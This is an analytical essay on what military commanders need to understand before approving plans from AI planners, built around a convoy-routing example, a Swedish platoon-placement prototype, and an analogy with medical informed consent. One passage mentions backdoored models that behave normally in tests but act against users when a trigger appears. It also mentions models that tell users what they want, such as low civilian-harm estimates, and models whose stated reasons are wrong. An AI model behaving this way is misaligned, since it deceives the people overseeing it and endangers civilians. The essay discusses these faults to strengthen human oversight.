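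The north route burns the least fuel, which is a reason to take it, though a weak one when the depots are full. B knows this, which may make B's prediction seem more useful, but it is a fact about the road and would be just as good a reason if the planner had ranked north last. The planner's record might also be some reason to take the route, although Pfaff thinks records help least when a system proposes plans. But A and B predicting the planner would not improve its record.

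People can also judge a plan well after failing to predict it. Suppose the planner recommends leaving at noon, though the commander and the whole staff expected the convoy to wait for dark. The commander reads that wind in the valley usually grounds the enemy's small drones from noon until dusk. The commander knows this wind, checks the forecast, asks what the drivers should do if the wind drops, and approves the plan. Speith and colleagues' list of abilities suggests that predicting an output and assessing it are different skills.

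Some predictions do come from judgement. A commander who has studied the map may decide that the ridge route is best and expect any sensible planner to agree. If the screen then shows three other routes, the commander's wrong prediction would be more useful than either officer's correct one, because it gives the commander a good reason to ask why the ridge route is missing.

A's kind of prediction is useful too. If the valley route came first one night, A would notice immediately and might trace the change to a closed bridge or a faulty update. A headquarters should probably have somebody like A, but that person doesn't have to be the commander.

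A and B have predicted only what will appear on a screen, but commanders still need predictions about what will happen to the convoy and the people along the road.

### Knowing what the plan depends on

The north route depends on the bridge. If the enemy destroys it after the convoy leaves, trucks full of ammunition will have to stop beside the village on the near bank or turn around on a narrow road. A commander who hasn't thought about this can't tell whether tonight is a good night for the north route, and won't know when to call the convoy back. So the commander needs some what-if understanding of the plan to approve it properly.

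*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype planner from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that works out where to post platoons to stop an enemy battalion. Its plans depend heavily on its assumptions. The researchers tested it on a simulated attack at Rådmansö in Sweden, with 14 areas where the two sides could fight. Its best plan for seven platoons posts one infantry platoon forward to delay the enemy and five more in another area for the decisive battle.

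The plan wins in a simulation that leaves out terrain and weather and in which the enemy keeps to fixed routes however the fighting goes. If a real enemy met the forward platoon and changed route, five platoons would be waiting in the wrong place. The plan also has no spare platoons, because seven was the smallest number that could stop the enemy in these simulations. If one broke down on the way, the battle could be lost.

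A change in one assumption can also change the risk to civilians. In an imaginary case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, an analyst asks a system for ways to strike a target, and it proposes options that keep the risk to civilians low. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only what is already in the area, and the available munition has a larger blast radius. The officers must then weigh the chance of the target escaping against a greater danger to people nearby. A commander who remembered only that the first option was fairly safe would be approving a more dangerous strike than the one they had in mind.

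The commander needs to know the assumptions that would change the decision if they were false. Nobody can know every assumption behind a plan, and some errors are harmless. The Swedish program assumes that its own units travel at 30 kilometres an hour, for example, and a small error in that figure probably won't matter if they have hours to spare.

### Knowing what the planner left out

Without knowing about the ridge, the commander can still judge whether the north route is acceptable, but not whether it is better than the alternatives. That comparison matters because a risk that is acceptable when there is no other option may be unacceptable when a safer road uses only a little more fuel. The legal duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets rests on the same idea.

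A commander therefore needs what-if understanding of the framing, which means knowing what would have appeared under other criteria. The Swedish planner's scoring formula shows how much the criteria can decide. It gives each plan a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = *R* + 0.2 × (own losses) − 0.1 × (enemy losses)

*R* is the strength of the enemy force that breaks through. If an enemy platoon of strength *s* gets through instead of being destroyed, *R* rises by *s* and enemy losses fall by *s*, so the score rises by 1.1*s*. Losing five of one's own platoons of the same strength raises the score by only 0.2 × 5*s*, or *s*. The planner therefore ranks a plan that loses five platoons above one that lets one enemy platoon through, if the plans are otherwise equal.

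That trade-off could be right in one battle and terrible in another. The formula also has no term for civilians, so two plans that differ only in how many villagers they endanger get the same score.

Schubert and colleagues recognise that showing a commander only the best plan would leave her to accept or reject it. Their planner therefore groups similar plans and shows the ten best groups, which gives her a real choice of where to put the platoons. But with ten platoons, the planner tries only about 4,500 of about 289 billion possible placements, and all the plans it shows have scored well on the same formula. A plan that spared a village by letting a few enemy vehicles through would probably not be shown.

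People are bad at noticing this kind of gap. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, with a final branch for "all other problems". When a diagram left out some of the reasons, people should have judged "all other problems" more likely, but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. Both students and experienced garage mechanics made this mistake. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better for the missing branches, but not completely.

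*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a problem more important when the diagram split it into two branches. A screen with two versions of the north route might similarly make that route look better than it is. The experiments were about car faults, so they are only indirect evidence about commanders, but they give little reason to expect that experience alone would protect them.

Software can help people ask about what is missing. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool that answers questions about why a plan leaves something out. In their example, two trucks, each with three units of fuel, have to deliver packages. If a user asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the café, the tool answers that the plan then couldn't deliver package 3, or couldn't carry packages 2 and 3 in the same truck.

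The tool finds these answers by looking for *minimal unsolvable goal subsets*, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan can achieve the rest if any one is dropped. For tonight's convoy, "burn no more than 6,000 litres" and "pass fewer than 100 people" form such a set. The three displayed routes achieve the first goal and the ridge route achieves the second, but no route achieves both. If the commander asked why the plan doesn't pass fewer than 100 people, the answer would be that any plan that did would burn more than 6,000 litres. The commander would learn that a safer road exists and which limit ruled it out.

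This works only if somebody has entered the ceiling as a goal that the planner may give up. In Eifler and Hoffmann's tool, users can't change the amount of fuel in the trucks while planning. Somebody also has to enter the number of people beside each road.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), tested whether such answers help. They ran three planning tasks with 100 people each and let half of each group ask questions. In a task about a family's errands, the people who could ask found better plans throughout. In one with trucks and limited fuel, they did better after about 15 minutes. In a third, about a Mars rover, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, so the remaining questioners may have been more diligent than those who couldn't ask. The results are encouraging but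 probably overstate the benefit.

Many people may not know what to ask. In a pilot study reported in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), people without planning experience struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range, so the researchers added a program that suggests some. This seems useful, but a list of suggested questions can have the same gap as a list of routes. If nobody has given the software information about civilians, it is unlikely to suggest asking about them.

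The commander doesn't need a list of everything the planner dropped, since every decision leaves out countless options and no commander could consider them all. It would have been enough to know that the planner ranks routes by fuel and cuts off at 6,000 litres, and to ask whether any route with far fewer people beside it had just missed the cutoff. Without knowing and asking that much, people end up in the position the Royal Australian Air Force warns about, where they "approve outcomes they never truly examined".

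### Knowing how the software works inside

The Swedish program creates new plans either by moving one platoon in an existing plan or by using a *genetic algorithm*, which mostly combines two existing plans. Schubert and colleagues got the best results by using the first method 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. A commander doesn't need to know this to approve or refuse the program's plans well. Knowing that the search involves chance would help, because a second run might find a better plan, but the commander can learn that without knowing how the search works.

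The hard cases are faults that nobody could see on the screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced AI models. Somebody may have tampered with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its users when a particular signal appears. A model may also give the answers its users want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. A commander with the other four kinds of understanding could still approve a bad plan because of a false estimate.

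The commander needs good reason to believe that capable people have looked for faults in the model, and a way to check important estimates against another source. A course on neural networks wouldn't be enough, because specialists can miss such faults even after months of studying a model, and the commander has only minutes. Approval therefore depends on someone understanding the model's internals, but that person can be an engineer rather than the commander.

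If the planner is a language model, there may be no formula for an engineer to read. Its output may include an explanation that it ranked the routes by safety, but a model's stated reason can be wrong, as Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with the list of television shows illustrated. It would be safer for the staff to run the planner again with the ceiling removed, or with an instruction to avoid villages, and see which routes appear. This tests the framing directly and doesn't require examining the model's internals.

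### Grasping the reasons for the choice

Suppose the commander knows about the ridge route, the 40 people, the outdated ceiling and what could go wrong on each road, and still chooses north because the lives of people in that valley don't seem important. The commander has all the facts about the roads and the software, but the approval fails because the commander doesn't grasp a moral reason against the plan.

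The ridge route burns 1,400 litres more than the north route and endangers 860 fewer people. If the depots are full, the choice seems easy. It would be harder if a field hospital needed those 1,400 litres to run its generators overnight. Someone who understands the reasons for the choice can see why the hospital matters and how the answer might change if the hospital had a spare tank.

A commander should listen to a legal adviser about what the law forbids, but following that advice isn't enough, because the law leaves room for judgement and the facts may change after the advice is given. If refugees then start walking along the ridge road, a commander who remembers only "take the ridge" may send the convoy into them. Hills sees this weakness in people who defer on moral questions.

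Ringquist and Thompson, who teach US Army officers, discuss this ability in Aristotle's terms in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). *Phronesis*, or practical wisdom, is the ability to work out what one should do in a particular situation. Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice, as they become brave by doing brave things. So Ringquist and Thompson worry that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI will lose their practical wisdom, even if its recommendations are accurate. They also say that people who routinely ignore a helpful tool may lack prudence.

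They give a philosophical argument for this loss and do not measure it. But the loss seems plausible, and if it occurs, a commander who grasps the reasons today may grasp them less well after a thousand quick approvals.

### Staffs, briefings and lack of time

Commanders have always approved plans from staff officers whose thinking they couldn't inspect, and those officers, too, have blind spots and favourite ideas. Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) point out that staffs war-game their plans by hand, often leave assumptions untested, and may consider very few alternatives. A program that tries 4,500 plans could easily miss fewer good ones.

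This is a good reason not to require knowledge of the software's internals, since we don't require the equivalent for people. But it doesn't show that commanders can ignore the framing. They can ask a staff officer which routes the staff rejected and why, and they usually discuss the criteria with the staff before planning begins. A sensible officer who saw that the safest road exceeded an old fuel limit by 3 percent would probably mention it without being asked, because officers know that commanders care about this.

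Engineers could build a planner that, like a good staff, flags any route that narrowly misses one limit but is much better in another respect. A bad staff might not mention such a route. So the same standard should apply to both, and a commander should be able to find out what either one discarded. Even then, a staff's blind spot affects one headquarters, whereas a program may leave out the same kind of option in every headquarters that uses it.

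The commander can often rely on a briefing from a trustworthy officer instead of studying any of this, as long as the officer understands the framing or the commander knows to ask about it. An officer who says "north uses the least fuel, but we dropped a ridge road with hardly anyone on it to save 200 litres" has given the commander most of what they need. But a trustworthy officer who has seen only the three displayed routes can't tell the commander about the ridge road.

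A briefing written by a language model needs more care. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can produce false statements that sound confident and made-up justifications, and can make people more likely to accept bad recommendations. CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, much as Pfaff separates puzzles from mysteries. A good briefing would present the two kinds of prediction separately, so that a guess about whether the enemy will attack the bridge tonight doesn't look as certain as the fuel figure.

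Commanders may also have no time for questions. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software that could leave people very little time to think. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) describes a study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, which found that leaders slowed down as they questioned an AI's recommendations. A commander who asks several questions about each option could lose to an enemy who decides faster by asking none.

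In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that human approval at the end comes too late, because algorithms may already have constrained the choice. Approval at every step would be too slow, so they want to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights.

This is a sensible answer to the lack of time. But the fuel ceiling was also a human preference built into the software beforehand, and it caused the mistake. If commanders set their criteria in advance, they need to understand the framing better, since nobody will review it later. They also need to attach conditions to their guidance, such as "keep to 6,000 litres until the depots are half full". They will often have a little more time than "seconds" suggests. The Swedish planner takes about seven and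 a half minutes to find plans for ten platoons, which is long enough to check what it is counting.

### Plans that nobody can explain

Hill and Blair think the best plans may be the ones commanders understand least. They argue that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. One of their examples is a move the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake but which turned out to be pivotal. The other is Sherman's doubt about Grant's Vicksburg campaign. An army that rejects every plan it can't explain may therefore lose to an army that accepts some of them.

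Some excellent plans may well look strange, but a commander can know a plan's risks without seeing why it is the best one. Sherman didn't see why Grant's plan would work, but he knew what failure would mean for an army without supply lines. A commander could approve a strange plan after learning its assumptions, how bad failure would be and when it would still be possible to turn back. This what-if understanding doesn't require retracing the machine's reasoning.

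Go is also unusual in having fixed rules and one agreed aim, so nobody had to consider whether AlphaGo's move endangered civilians. In war, a plan can look brilliant because it scores well on the wrong measure, and a commander who gives up on understanding such a plan can't tell it from a good one. Vicksburg also differs from an unexplained AI plan because Sherman, who didn't understand the plan, wasn't the one who approved it, and Grant presumably did understand it.

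Hill and Blair propose having several independently developed AIs work on the same problem. A plan would reach the commander only if the systems agreed, and people would investigate any disagreement. They compare this to artillery, where crews fire only if independent calculations match. This check would catch many errors. If three systems each make a bad calculation one night in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will do so on only one night in a thousand.

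However, the errors may not be independent. If all three systems use a map that is wrong one night in 20, they may all recommend crossing the same missing bridge on those nights. And if all three have a 6,000-litre ceiling, they will all rule out the ridge route every time. Agreement can show that the systems calculated correctly from their inputs, but not that the limits were right. To test the framing, the army would have to give the systems different criteria and compare the results.

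### What a patient has to understand

Medicine has a developed standard, *informed consent*, for approving a plan that someone else drew up. A patient has to understand what a treatment will probably do, its serious risks and the reasonable alternatives. Patients don't have to understand the biology, and with drugs such as lithium even their doctors don't fully understand it.

In a leading British case, a doctor didn't mention an alternative to her patient. Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, had a 9 to 10 percent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a natural birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about this risk, partly because the doctor thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. This happened, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about important risks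 and any reasonable alternatives. Montgomery had agreed to a natural birth without the information she needed to compare it with a caesarean.

The comparison supports much of what we have said about commanders, who, like patients, need to know the consequences and the alternatives but can leave the mechanism to others. But doctors also filter the options before patients see them. In *McCulloch* (2023), the same court ruled that doctors don't have to mention a treatment they consider unreasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports their view. The planner's ceiling had no such support, since the supply officer who set it would presumably have raised it once the depots were full.

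The comparison between the patient and the convoy's commander fails because they put different people at risk. Patients mainly risk their own bodies, so they are entitled to refuse a good treatment for a silly reason, or to tell the doctor to spare them the details. The commander is risking the lives of drivers and villagers, and the villagers haven't agreed to the risk. So the commander isn't entitled to refuse to hear about the ridge route, and must be able to justify the decision to the villagers.

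A patient's consent allows a surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault, but a commander's approval can't make it acceptable to endanger 900 people unnecessarily, however well informed the commander is. A commander can also change the ceiling and ask for a new list, while a patient can usually only accept or refuse what doctors offer.

### Questions that reveal each kind of understanding

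An examiner, or a commander preparing to approve a plan, could use questions like these. The details should change each time, because people can memorise answers. "I don't know, but I can run it again without the ceiling" is a good answer to a question about the framing. The question about reasons has no single correct answer, so the examiner should check whether the explanation would still make sense in a slightly different case.

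| Kind of understanding | Question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the ranking | In what order will the planner list the routes tonight? | North, south, valley |
| What-if understanding of the plan | The enemy destroys the bridge ten minutes after the convoy leaves. What happens next? | Where the trucks would stop or turn around, who lives there, and the last point at which the convoy could turn back |
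| What-if understanding of the framing | Which route would come first if the planner ranked them by the number of people beside the road? | The ridge route, and that it isn't on the screen because it is 200 litres over the ceiling |
| Knowledge of the internals | How does the planner estimate fuel for a road that no convoy has used? | The method and the data behind it, which the commander may leave to an engineer |
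| Grasp of the reasons | Would you burn another 1,400 litres to endanger 860 fewer people? What would change your mind? | A reason that also applies to a new case, such as one in which a hospital needs the fuel |
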